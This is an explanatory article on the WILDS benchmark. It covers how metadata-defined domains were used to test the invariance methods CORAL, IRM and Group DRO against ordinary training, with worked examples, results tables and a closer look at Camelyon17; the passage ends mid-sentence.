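# Metadata-defined domains in the WILDS benchmark and how invariance methods fared on them

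## What WILDS measures and how metadata becomes a domain

WILDS is a machine learning benchmark, a collection of datasets with fixed training and test portions and fixed metrics, on which researchers can compare training methods. It tests for a common failure in which a model does well on data that resemble its training data but markedly worse on data from a hospital, camera or country that the training data left out. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), a large group centred on Stanford University, presented it in the paper *WILDS*.

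WILDS uses recorded metadata to divide each of its ten datasets into domains. A domain is a group of data points that share a metadata value, such as one hospital or one camera, and WILDS treats each domain as a separate data distribution. The hope was that training methods could use the domain labels to find patterns that hold in every domain and discard those that hold only in some. In the baseline experiments of the WILDS paper's 2021 version, these methods rarely beat ordinary training that ignores the labels.

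### Why a model fails in a new place

Most machine learning methods rest on the assumption that training and test data are independent samples from one distribution. Where the two distributions differ, there is a distribution shift. The ordinary way to train, empirical risk minimization (ERM), takes no account of this possibility. It pools all the training examples and looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss,

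$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula has no term for the origin of an example. Any pattern that lowers the average loss is worth learning, including patterns that come from the way people happened to collect the data.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Similarly, hospitals stain tissue differently, and a tumour classifier may depend on colours that another hospital's slides lack. A camera trap (a motion-triggered camera that ecologists leave in the wild) repeatedly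 photographs the same background and the few species that live there, so a network may learn to associate the two.

Arjovsky and colleagues argued that the usual practice of shuffling examples before splitting them into training and test sets makes this worse. Shuffling makes the two sets look alike, but it destroys the information about which patterns hold when the source changes. They proposed keeping the sources separate and favouring patterns that are stable across them. WILDS provides real data separated by source in this way.

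### Mixtures of domains

Each data point in WILDS is a triple $(x, y, d)$: an input, a label and a domain. Every domain $d$ has a fixed distribution $P_d$, and the training and test distributions are mixtures of these with different weights:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

The weight $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is the share of the training data that comes from domain $d$. The shift between training and test comes entirely from changes in these weights, since each $P_d$ stays fixed. The training algorithm receives $d$ for every example. At test time the model receives $x$ and, in some applications, $d$.

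In domain generalization, the training and test domains do not overlap, and the goal is usually a low average error on the new domains. Camelyon17 (tumour detection across hospitals) and iWildCam (species recognition across camera traps) are of this type. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, though perhaps rarely, and models are judged on the domain where they do worst. For example, a classifier of toxic comments should work for comments that mention any demographic group, including groups that few training comments mention.

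Several of the datasets test a model on unseen domains and also on how well it performs across groups. In FMoW, a set of satellite images, the model is tested on later years than those in the training data and must also do well in every region of the world, all of which appear in training. PovertyMap tests the model on unseen countries and requires it to do well in both urban and rural areas. The Amazon reviews dataset tests the model on unseen users and scores it on those for whom it performs poorly.

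The formalism does not limit how the distributions $P_d$ can differ. Images may look different from one hospital to another, species frequencies may vary between cameras (label shift), and the same visual feature may imply different levels of wealth in different countries. A method that looks for something stable across domains can work only if it exists, which the triple $(x, y, d)$ does not guarantee.

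The WILDS team had to choose which metadata fields define a domain. According to the documentation of the WILDS software package, each example comes with a set of metadata fields, and an object called a Grouper turns one or more of them into a group label. For iWildCam, the field is the camera's location, but the records also include the date and the burst of images to which a photograph belongs. The Amazon records include product, category and time. The team based its choices on the intended application and partly on experimental results. On the Amazon data, they also tried shifts across product categories and across time, and found that many of those shifts caused only modest drops in accuracy.

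### Which datasets got in

Koh and colleagues set three conditions for including a dataset. The shift had to substantially reduce the performance of standard models. The task, score and split had to correspond to a real use, which the team judged with specialists in each field. The dataset also had to offer what they called "potential leverage", meaning training data from several domains, with the domain and other metadata attached, so that a method had some chance of learning to handle the shift.

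The WILDS paper considers the realism of the data, the task and the split separately, because each can be artificial while the others are realistic. A pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested only on night-time ones uses real photographs, but no sensible developer would build it that way. Holding out a hospital is more realistic, because developers do train medical models on data from a handful of hospitals and then hope to use them in many more.

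WILDS required a performance drop, which excluded a number of candidate datasets. *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the conference slides by David, Kundaje and colleagues, reports no substantial drop between day and night in a set of driving images, provided the training set is diverse enough. Data on police stops in New York showed large disparities between racial groups, but models fitted specifically to the worst-served groups did no better on them, so the group could not attribute the disparities to a shift. WILDS therefore contains only cases where ERM was already known to lose accuracy, and it can't be used to estimate how often a change of hospital, user or place does harm in general.

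Later experiments tested the idea behind the leverage condition. Koh and colleagues hoped methods could use the labels to learn models "invariant to domain-specific features". Earlier work on similar tissue slides gave some grounds for this hope. It had identified staining as the main difference between hospitals, and training on slides from several hospitals exposes a model to several stains. Koh and colleagues also noted that people adapt easily to pictures from a new camera.

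### Chosen environments and found ones

Much of the earlier evidence for invariance methods came from tests whose domains the researchers had built themselves. The best known is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour agreed with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

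In the training data, colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape, which is right only 75% of the time. ERM therefore tends to learn colour, and its accuracy drops sharply at test. A model that ignored colour would get 75% in all three environments, which *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a later invariance method, gives as the ideal test accuracy. The hint a method needs is that the link between colour and label changes in strength between the two training environments, while the link between shape and label does not.

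This works because the designers arranged it. Arjovsky and colleagues stated that the environments must differ enough to expose the unstable pattern and must share an underlying relation worth finding. Two random halves of a dataset don't differ enough. They warned that splitting by an arbitrary variable may produce plenty of diversity but still introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest.

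The domains in WILDS come from metadata, and nobody arranged them to separate the useful features from the useless ones. A hospital number records where a slide came from, and whether the five hospitals differ in a way that achieves this separation is an open empirical question. Koh and colleagues accepted that constructed tests are useful for controlled analysis, but objected that success on them need not carry over to real-world shifts. They cited earlier work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently harmed it on satellite images.

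### Five datasets

The five datasets below cover a wide range in the number of domains, from a handful of hospitals to thousands of users.

| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain field | Domains | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Small patch of a lymph-node slide | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital | 5 | Average accuracy |
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photograph | One of 182 classes (species, or "empty") | Camera | 323 | Macro F1 |
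| FMoW | Satellite image | One of 62 building or land-use types | Year and world region | 16 × 5 | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image with 8 channels | Index of household assets | Country, and urban or rural | 23 × 2 | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | Text of a product review | 1 to 5 stars | User | 2,586 (see below) | Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile |

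Macro F1 averages a per-species score that combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. For PovertyMap, the correlation is Pearson's $r$ between predicted and actual wealth.

The number of users in the Amazon dataset is uncertain because Koh and colleagues' paper gives conflicting figures. Its overview lists 2,586, which equals the appendix's count of training users plus one of its two sets of unseen users. All three sets together contain 3,920 users. The main text lists 5,008 training users and the appendix lists 1,252, but only the appendix's review counts add up to the dataset's stated total.

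### Splits and the choice of a model

For domain generalization, WILDS divides the domains into training, validation and test groups. A model's performance on the test group is its out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Most datasets also have in-distribution (ID) sets of new examples from the training domains, such as photographs taken by the training cameras on other days.

Koh and colleagues used the OOD validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training. Its domains occur in neither the training nor the test set, so it approximates the test on unseen domains. On Camelyon17, this raised ERM's average test accuracy to 70.3%, from 65.8% with selection on ID data. On iWildCam it raised macro F1 from 29.8 to 31.0, and on the other three datasets it made little or no difference. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that ERM in WILDS therefore uses some domain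 information, because the metadata determine which data guide the choice of model. They also note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found selection on ID data to work better on DomainBed, an earlier collection of domain generalization tests.

### How large the drop is

Saying that a shift lowers a model's score by 20 points requires a score for the same model without the shift. The easiest of several ways to get one is the train-to-train comparison, which subtracts the OOD score from the model's score on held-out data from its training domains. But the two scores come from different test data, so the gap can reflect how hard the data are as well as the shift. Koh and colleagues illustrate the problem with another of their datasets, for detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to pick out. A model tested on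 one of those regions will score lower even if it was trained on data from that region.

A cleaner comparison would train a second model only on the test domains, but these rarely contain enough labelled data. WILDS instead uses a mixed-to-test comparison, which moves some test-domain data into the training set and evaluates on the rest, so the difficulty of the test stays about the same. A high score also shows that one model can handle both sets of domains. The score may still understate the performance possible on the test domains, because the model has to fit the original training domains as well.

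The table shows the ERM scores from the paper's main comparison, which used standard networks of the time (ResNet and DenseNet for images, DistilBERT for text). The last column shows the gap from a different comparison in the same paper. All figures except PovertyMap's are percentages or points on a 100-point scale.

| Dataset | ID comparison | ID | OOD | Gap | Gap by another comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
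| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | 11.9 (mixed-to-test) |
| iWildCam | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | None available |
| FMoW | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 26.0 (train-to-train) |
| PovertyMap | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.12 (train-to-train) |
| Amazon | Average against 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 | 3.5 (10th percentile, seen against unseen users) |

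The mixed comparison, which moves some test-domain data into training, shrinks the apparent drop on FMoW by more than a third. It halves the gap on Camelyon17, but the smaller figure is probably an underestimate, because only one of the test hospital's ten slides was moved into training and accuracy varied a great deal between repeated runs. On PovertyMap the gap grows, but by an amount well within the variation between the different sets of held-out countries. The WILDS paper did not run the mixed comparison for iWildCam. It relied on the random assignment of cameras to splits, which should make the training and test cameras about equally hard, but it reported large differences between cameras and recommended running the mixed comparison.

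The 18.1-point gap on Amazon instead measures inequality between users. Both of its main figures come from the same unseen users, one as the average accuracy over all reviews and the other as the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy at that percentile was 57.3% for users in the training set and 53.8% for new users. An invariance method that removed the whole effect of unfamiliar users could therefore have gained about 3.5 points.

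## How CORAL, IRM and Group DRO use domain labels, and how they scored

Koh and colleagues tried to close these gaps with three existing methods: CORAL, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and Group DRO. All three need the domain labels because they work with the average loss in each domain separately. For a model $f$ and a domain $d$, that loss is

$$R_d(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(f(x),\, y)\big].$$

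ERM's pooled average gives a large domain more weight than a small one.

### CORAL

Sun and Saenko proposed CORAL (correlation alignment) in 2016 for domain adaptation, where the training algorithm also receives unlabelled data from the test domain. Other researchers later adapted it to domain generalization, where only the training domains are available.

The method treats a network as two parts. A featurizer $\Phi$ turns the input into a vector of features (the activations of the last layer), and a classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction. CORAL computes the mean $\mu_d$ and the covariance matrix $C_d$ of the features in each domain and penalizes differences between domains:

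$$\min_{w,\Phi}\; \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} R_d(w\circ\Phi) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{D(D-1)}\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\|\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\|^2+\|C_d-C_{d'}\|_F^2\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the number of training domains. The first sum is the ordinary loss, with each domain counted equally. The second sum averages a mismatch penalty over all pairs of domains. For each pair, the penalty is the squared distance between the two mean vectors plus the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices. Implementations may scale these terms by different constants. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss.

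If one hospital's slides are pinker than another's, a feature that measures pinkness has a different mean at each hospital, so the network can lower CORAL's penalty by dropping that feature. But the penalty doesn't use the label $y$, so CORAL also discourages features whose means differ because the domains contain different proportions of each class, such as a stripe detector when one camera photographs more zebras than another.

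### Invariant risk minimization

IRM allows the features to be distributed differently in each domain. What it tries to keep constant is the relation between the features and the label. Arjovsky and colleagues stated the goal as a constrained problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{d} R_d(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_d(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every training domain } d.$$

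The constraint means that refitting the final classifier on any single domain, with the features frozen, would give the same $w$. A background feature violates the constraint if its best weight is large at one camera and small at another.

Solving this directly is hard because every constraint contains its own optimization problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in each domain. The penalty is based on the slope of the loss with respect to $w$, which is zero when $w$ is optimal and changes smoothly nearby. They showed that the distance between $w$ and the domain's best classifier works poorly as a penalty. As the network shrinks an unstable feature towards zero, the best classifier's weight on that feature keeps growing, so the distance jumps at exactly the solution that training should reach.

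One loophole remained. With a free classifier, the network could shrink the features and enlarge $w$ to match, which would drive the penalty towards zero without changing a single prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues closed it by fixing $w$ at the number 1 and letting $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{d}\Big( R_d(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,R_d(w\cdot\Phi)\,\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big).$$

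The term $w\cdot\Phi$ is the model's output multiplied by $w$. The gradient $\nabla_w$ at $w=1$ measures how a domain's loss changes when all outputs are scaled up slightly. If the gradient is negative, scaling the outputs up would lower the loss, and if it is positive, scaling them down would. The penalty is zero only when the current scale is best for every domain.

### A worked example

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, both equally common, and the loss is the squared error $(f(x)-y)^2$. There are two training domains, and the input $x$ has two features, each also $+1$ or $-1$. The shortcut feature agrees with $y$ in 90% of cases in the first domain and 80% in the second. The stable feature agrees with $y$ in 75% of cases in both domains.

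Take a model that multiplies one feature $z$ by a number $a$. Write $m_d$ for the average of $z\cdot y$ in domain $d$, which is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. For the shortcut this is 0.8 in the first domain and 0.6 in the second, and for the stable feature it is 0.5 in both. Since $z^2$ and $y^2$ always equal 1,

$$R_d(w\cdot az) = w^2a^2 - 2wa\,m_d + 1,\qquad \nabla_w R_d\,\big|_{w=1} = 2a\,(a-m_d).$$

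The best scale in a domain is therefore $a=m_d$. For the shortcut, this is 0.8 in one domain and 0.6 in the other, and ERM yields the average, 0.7. For the stable feature, it is 0.5 in both.

| Model | Loss, first domain | Loss, second domain | Mean loss | Gradients | Mean squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × shortcut | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.51 | −0.14 and +0.14 | 0.0196 |
| 0.5 × stable feature | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

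Without the penalty, the shortcut's total is 0.51, well below the stable feature's 0.75. The penalty raises the shortcut's total to $0.51+0.0196\lambda$ and leaves the stable feature's unchanged. If these two models are the only choices, the stable one has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.24/0.0196$, or about 12. At $\lambda=1$ the shortcut's total is 0.53, so IRM selects the shortcut, as ERM does.

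In a new domain where the shortcut agrees with $y$ only 10% of the time, the shortcut model's loss rises to 2.61, while the stable model's stays at 0.75. A model that always outputs zero would have a loss of 1. Its penalty would also be zero, so training still needs the ordinary loss to rule it out.

The threshold of 12 depends on the loss function. Halving the squared error, as some authors do, halves the difference in loss but divides the squared gradient by four, which raises the threshold to about 24. A $\lambda$ that suits one task therefore may not suit another.

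Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analysed a problem with the same agreement rates but let the model combine both features. ERM then follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree, so when the shortcut's agreement falls to 10%, ERM is wrong 90% of the time. At these agreement rates, both the exact form of IRM and the simplified form behind IRMv1 use only the stable feature, and their accuracy doesn't drop. At some other agreement rates, they found that the simplified form does worse than ERM in the new domain.

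CORAL would not penalize the shortcut model. The two labels are equally common, so the shortcut has mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains, however often it agrees with $y$. CORAL would penalize only a network that kept both features, because their covariance would differ between domains. If the two features err independently, the covariance is 0.4 in the first domain and 0.3 in the second.

### Group DRO

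Group DRO stands for group distributionally robust optimization. It minimizes the loss of whichever training domain is currently worst:

$$\min_f\; \max_{d}\; R_d(f).$$

The loss on any mixture of the training domains is a weighted average of the values $R_d$, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model with a low worst-domain loss will therefore keep a low loss however the proportions of the training domains change. Group DRO was developed for this kind of change, called subpopulation shift. The guarantee doesn't extend to an unseen hospital, because its data are not a mixture of the training hospitals' data.

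Group DRO may also keep a shortcut. In the example above, the shortcut scaled by 0.6 has losses of 0.40 and 0.64. Group DRO would choose it because its worst loss is lower than the stable feature's 0.75. Arjovsky and colleagues noted more generally that, under mild conditions, the solution of such a worst-case problem is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the domain losses. Group DRO changes how much each domain counts but has no term that penalizes features that vary between domains.

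In practice, training adjusts the weights as it goes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, print code in which all domains start with the same weight $q_d$. At every step the algorithm updates the weights and then trains on the weighted loss $\sum_d q_d R_d$:

$$q_d \leftarrow \frac{q_d\, e^{\eta R_d}}{\sum_{d'} q_{d'}\, e^{\eta R_{d'}}}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the domain weights change. With $\eta = 0.01$, the value in WILDS, if one domain's loss stays at 1.0 and another's at 0.5, the first has about 1.6 times the weight of the second after 100 steps and about 150 times after 1,000. The gap in loss normally narrows before then, because training concentrates on the harder domain. But if that domain is harder only because its labels are noisy, its loss stays high and it can dominate training. Koh and colleagues point out that a large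 network can eventually fit almost every training example, leaving little loss in any domain to reweight, so they relied on stopping training early.

### How the WILDS team ran the comparison

Koh and colleagues first tuned settings such as the learning rate for ERM, and generally reused them for the other three methods. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 for CORAL and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for IRM, and kept the default step size for Group DRO. This procedure favours ERM somewhat, because a learning rate that suits plain training may not suit training with a heavy penalty.

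The weights tried for IRM were also low compared with those in other work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew the weight at random from 0.1 to 100,000. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports an IRM run with a weight of 91,257, applied only after the first 190 of 500 training steps. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a search over four weights from 10,000 to 100,000. Both papers used the small two-layer network from the original IRM experiments, so their weights may not carry over to the much larger networks in WILDS. Within the WILDS range, the smallest weight did best on the validation data for most datasets, so there is little reason to think a larger one would have helped.

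Networks train on small batches of examples, and CORAL and IRM need several examples from a domain in the same batch to estimate its feature statistics (CORAL) or its gradient (IRM). Some WILDS datasets have thousands of domains, too many to fit in one batch, so the data loader picked a few domains and drew examples from each. The default was eight, so a batch of 32 held four domains. Eight examples give only a rough estimate of a covariance matrix for hundreds or thousands of features.

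By default, the loader in the WILDS package picks domains with equal probability. If one domain has 100 examples and another has 10,000, each example in the small domain is sampled 100 times as often. CORAL and IRM in WILDS thus differ from ERM both in having a penalty and in giving small domains more weight, and either could cause a difference in score. Group DRO also sampled domains uniformly, but only to make training more stable, since its objective depends on the worst domain and not on how many examples each domain has.

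Koh and colleagues selected models on OOD validation data for every method. For ERM, this lowered ID performance compared with selecting on ID validation data. ID accuracy on Camelyon17 fell from 98.7% to 93.2%, and the ID correlation on PovertyMap fell from 0.65 to 0.62. On iWildCam, FMoW and Amazon, the drop was less than a point. The published comparison of the two selection rules covers only ERM, so it does not show whether CORAL or IRM would have done better or worse with ID selection.

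### The scores of 2021

The results cover all ten WILDS datasets, including five that the first section did not describe in detail:

- RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells. The model must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received, and the domains are experimental batches.
- OGB-MolPCBA asks for the results of 128 laboratory tests on a molecule. The domains are scaffolds, meaning groups of molecules with a similar structure.
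- GlobalWheat is the wheat-head dataset, with a domain for each session in which someone photographed a field.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and its domains are the demographic groups that comments mention.
- Py150 asks for the next word of a computer program, and its domains are code repositories.

The table gives each dataset's official OOD score, where higher is better, with the standard deviation in brackets. Most entries average three training runs, but Camelyon17 uses ten because its results vary so much, CivilComments uses five, and PovertyMap uses five different splits of the countries.

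| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 32.8 (0.1) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) | 28.4 (0.3) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) | 17.9 (0.5) | 15.6 (0.3) |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) | Not run | Not run |
| CivilComments | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) | 65.6 (1.3) | 66.3 (2.1) |
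| FMoW | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.9 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) |

Koh and colleagues did not run CORAL or IRM on GlobalWheat because neither method is easy to adapt to a task where the model must draw boxes around objects.

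Excluding CivilComments, the table contains 25 comparisons between ERM and another method. ERM has the higher average in 24 of them, and CORAL beats it by 1.8 points on iWildCam. But no method trails ERM by more than 2.3 points on FMoW and Amazon, and no difference on PovertyMap exceeds the variation between splits. The domain labels therefore seem to have made little difference on these three datasets.

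On other datasets, the methods scored far below ERM. IRM scored less than half as high as ERM on iWildCam and just over a quarter as high on RxRx1. On OGB-MolPCBA, CORAL and IRM both scored about ten points below ERM, many times the spread between runs. Both objectives include the ordinary loss, so with a small enough penalty, either method should come close to ERM trained with the same sampling. Drops this large suggest that even the smallest penalty weight on the grid was too large for some datasets, or that the sampling itself lowered scores. The table can't separate these causes because it has no column for uniform sampling without a penalty.

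Koh and colleagues remained optimistic because CORAL and Group DRO were developed for other problem settings, and future methods might make better use of the many domains and rich metadata in WILDS.

### Why CivilComments looks different

CivilComments is the only WILDS dataset with a pure subpopulation shift. Its 448,000 comments were posted on online articles, and crowdworkers marked each one as toxic or not and recorded which of eight identities it mentioned, such as female, Muslim or Black. Koh and colleagues split the comments on each identity into toxic and non-toxic ones, which makes 16 overlapping groups, and scored a model by its lowest accuracy on any group. A classifier that treats the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity will do badly on the non-toxic comments that mention it.

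ERM classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in the worst group. Toxic comments are a minority in the data, and ERM missed many of them. It caught 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam.

For this dataset, Koh and colleagues did run the missing control, training models that sampled the groups equally but used no penalty or worst-case objective. One version balanced toxic and non-toxic comments. Another balanced four groups, formed by combining the toxicity label with whether the comment mentions Black identity.

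| Method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2 | 56.0 (3.6) |
| Equal sampling | Toxicity | 89.8 | 69.2 (0.9) |
| Group DRO | Toxicity | 90.2 | 69.1 (1.8) |
| Equal sampling | Toxicity × Black | 89.2 | 66.2 (1.2) |
| CORAL | Toxicity × Black | 88.7 | 65.6 (1.3) |
| IRM | Toxicity × Black | 88.8 | 66.3 (2.1) |
| Group DRO | Toxicity × Black | 89.9 | 70.0 (2.0) |

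CORAL and IRM beat ERM by about ten points, but equal sampling over the same four groups did just as well without either penalty. Adding the CORAL penalty lowered the score by 0.6 points and adding the IRM penalty raised it by 0.1, both well within the spread. Koh and colleagues concluded that the gains came from the sampling. They report that their search chose the lowest penalty weights, 10 for CORAL and 1 for IRM, but elsewhere they list 10 as the highest CORAL value in the range. The control runs support their conclusion whichever account is correct.

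Group DRO also did little better than a method that uses no demographic information. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments reached 69.2%, within a point of the best Group DRO result. A Group DRO model with 512 domains, one for every combination of toxicity and the eight identities, did about as well as the other Group DRO models.

The Group DRO model that grouped comments by toxicity alone still made different kinds of errors for different identities. On non-toxic comments, its accuracy was 72.2% for those that mention Black identity and 92.6% for those that mention Christians. On toxic comments, the figures were 79.6% and 69.2%, respectively. The team therefore tried the finer grouping, which slightly improved the results for comments that mention Black identity but worsened them for some others, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people.

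No method brought the worst group near the overall average. Annotators may disagree more often about comments on certain identities, which could explain some of the gap. Koh and colleagues cite a study by Adragna and others in which IRM helped minority groups on a simplified version of these comments, but that study used artificially constructed training and test environments, much like those in Colored MNIST.

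### The same pattern on DomainBed

An earlier large comparison had ended the same way. A few months before WILDS appeared, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then at Facebook AI Research, released DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets. Two, including Colored MNIST, are variants of the MNIST handwritten digits. Four contain pictures of objects from different sources or in different styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The seventh, Terra Incognita, has camera-trap photographs from four locations.

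Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that much of the reported progress in domain generalization came from uneven experiments. Papers used different networks and different rules for choosing settings, and some did not explain how they chose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore tested ERM and eight other methods under the same conditions, with 20 random combinations of settings per method for every held-out domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three ways of selecting a model: using held-out data from the training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, and using data from the test domain itself. The last is not a fair benchmark, since the test domain should be unknown, but it gives some idea of what better selection could achieve.

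| Average accuracy over seven datasets | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Leaving out one training domain | 63.8 | 63.9 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Selection on the test domain | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

None of the eight alternatives, including five not shown here, beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. On four standard datasets, ERM also beat the best results Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found in earlier papers, reaching 67.5% on Office-Home, for example, against a previous best of 65.5%. They attributed ERM's higher scores to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts) and careful tuning. They noted that other methods might still improve on ERM if given the same improvements.

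DomainBed searched over learning rates and other settings separately for each method, and it allowed IRM penalty weights of up to 100,000. These changes bear on two possible objections to the WILDS comparison, but neither produced a clear advantage over ERM. The search was still limited, because twenty random trials are few for a method with several extra settings.

On Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues had built to demonstrate IRM, the comparison with ERM depended heavily on how models were selected. IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% with selection on the training domains, but 70.2% and 58.5% with selection on the test domain. The search had produced IRM models that largely ignored colour, but selection on the training domains didn't favour them because colour predicts the label well there. IRM's small lead in the last row of the table comes from this dataset. On the other six, its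 average is 1.8 points below ERM's.

Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain why selection on ID data worked better on DomainBed but not on WILDS. DomainBed datasets have only a few domains, which are often very different from each other, so accuracy on held-out cartoons, for example, is a poor predictor of accuracy on photographs. Most WILDS datasets have many more domains, and their validation domains are more similar to the test domains.

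Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of their datasets posed realistic problems, because a developer who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. They proposed medical images from different hospitals as a better test, and Camelyon17 is such a dataset.

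## Hospitals as domains in Camelyon17

Camelyon17 looks like a favourable test for invariance methods because the main known difference between its hospitals, stain colour, is irrelevant to whether the tissue contains cancer. A method that learned to ignore colour should lose little accuracy at the training hospitals and gain accuracy at new ones.

### From slides to patches

The slides come from an earlier competition, also called CAMELYON17, on breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Koh and colleagues used the 50 slides on which pathologists had outlined the tumours by hand, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The competition included all five hospitals in both its training and test data, whereas WILDS separates the training and test data by hospital.

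A slide image can take up several gigabytes, so the team shrank the slides and cut them into patches of 96 × 96 pixels. Each patch covers a square of tissue just under a tenth of a millimetre wide. It counts as tumour if at least one pixel in its central 32 × 32 square lies inside a pathologist's outline. The rest of the patch only provides context.

The team also sampled the patches so that tumour and normal tissue are equally common at every hospital. Knowing the hospital therefore does not help predict the label, and label shift cannot explain a drop in accuracy or distort CORAL's penalty.

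| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive.

The ID validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches. Neighbouring patches start 32 pixels apart, so they can share two-thirds of their area, although their central squares never overlap. The network trained with ERM therefore reached its 93.2% accuracy on slides it had partly seen. Some of the 22.9-point drop at the test hospital could come from the change of slide rather than the change of hospital.

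### Why staining matters

Thin slices of tissue are nearly colourless, so laboratories dye them before examining them. The usual pair of dyes turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. The final colours depend on the dyes, how long the tissue stays in them and the scanner that photographs the slide.

A normal lymph node consists largely of small, tightly packed cells with dark nuclei. Tumour cells are bigger, so a patch of tumour can look paler. A network might learn a cutoff for paleness that works at three hospitals, and then mistake normal tissue for tumour at a hospital with a weaker stain. Paleness would be real evidence about the label, unlike the pasture behind a cow, but how pale the same tissue looks would vary between hospitals.

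### Ten runs of each method

The ten runs behind each Camelyon17 score differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The table shows the test scores and the scores at the validation hospital, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital | Standard error at test | Points below ERM at test |
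|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) | 2.0 | – |
| CORAL | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) | 2.4 | 10.8 ± 3.2 |
| IRM | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) | 2.6 | 6.1 ± 3.3 |
| Group DRO | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) | 2.3 | 1.9 ± 3.1 |

The standard deviation describes how far single runs scatter. The average of ten runs is steadier, and its standard error is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$. For a difference between two methods the errors combine, so the comparison of ERM with CORAL has a standard error of

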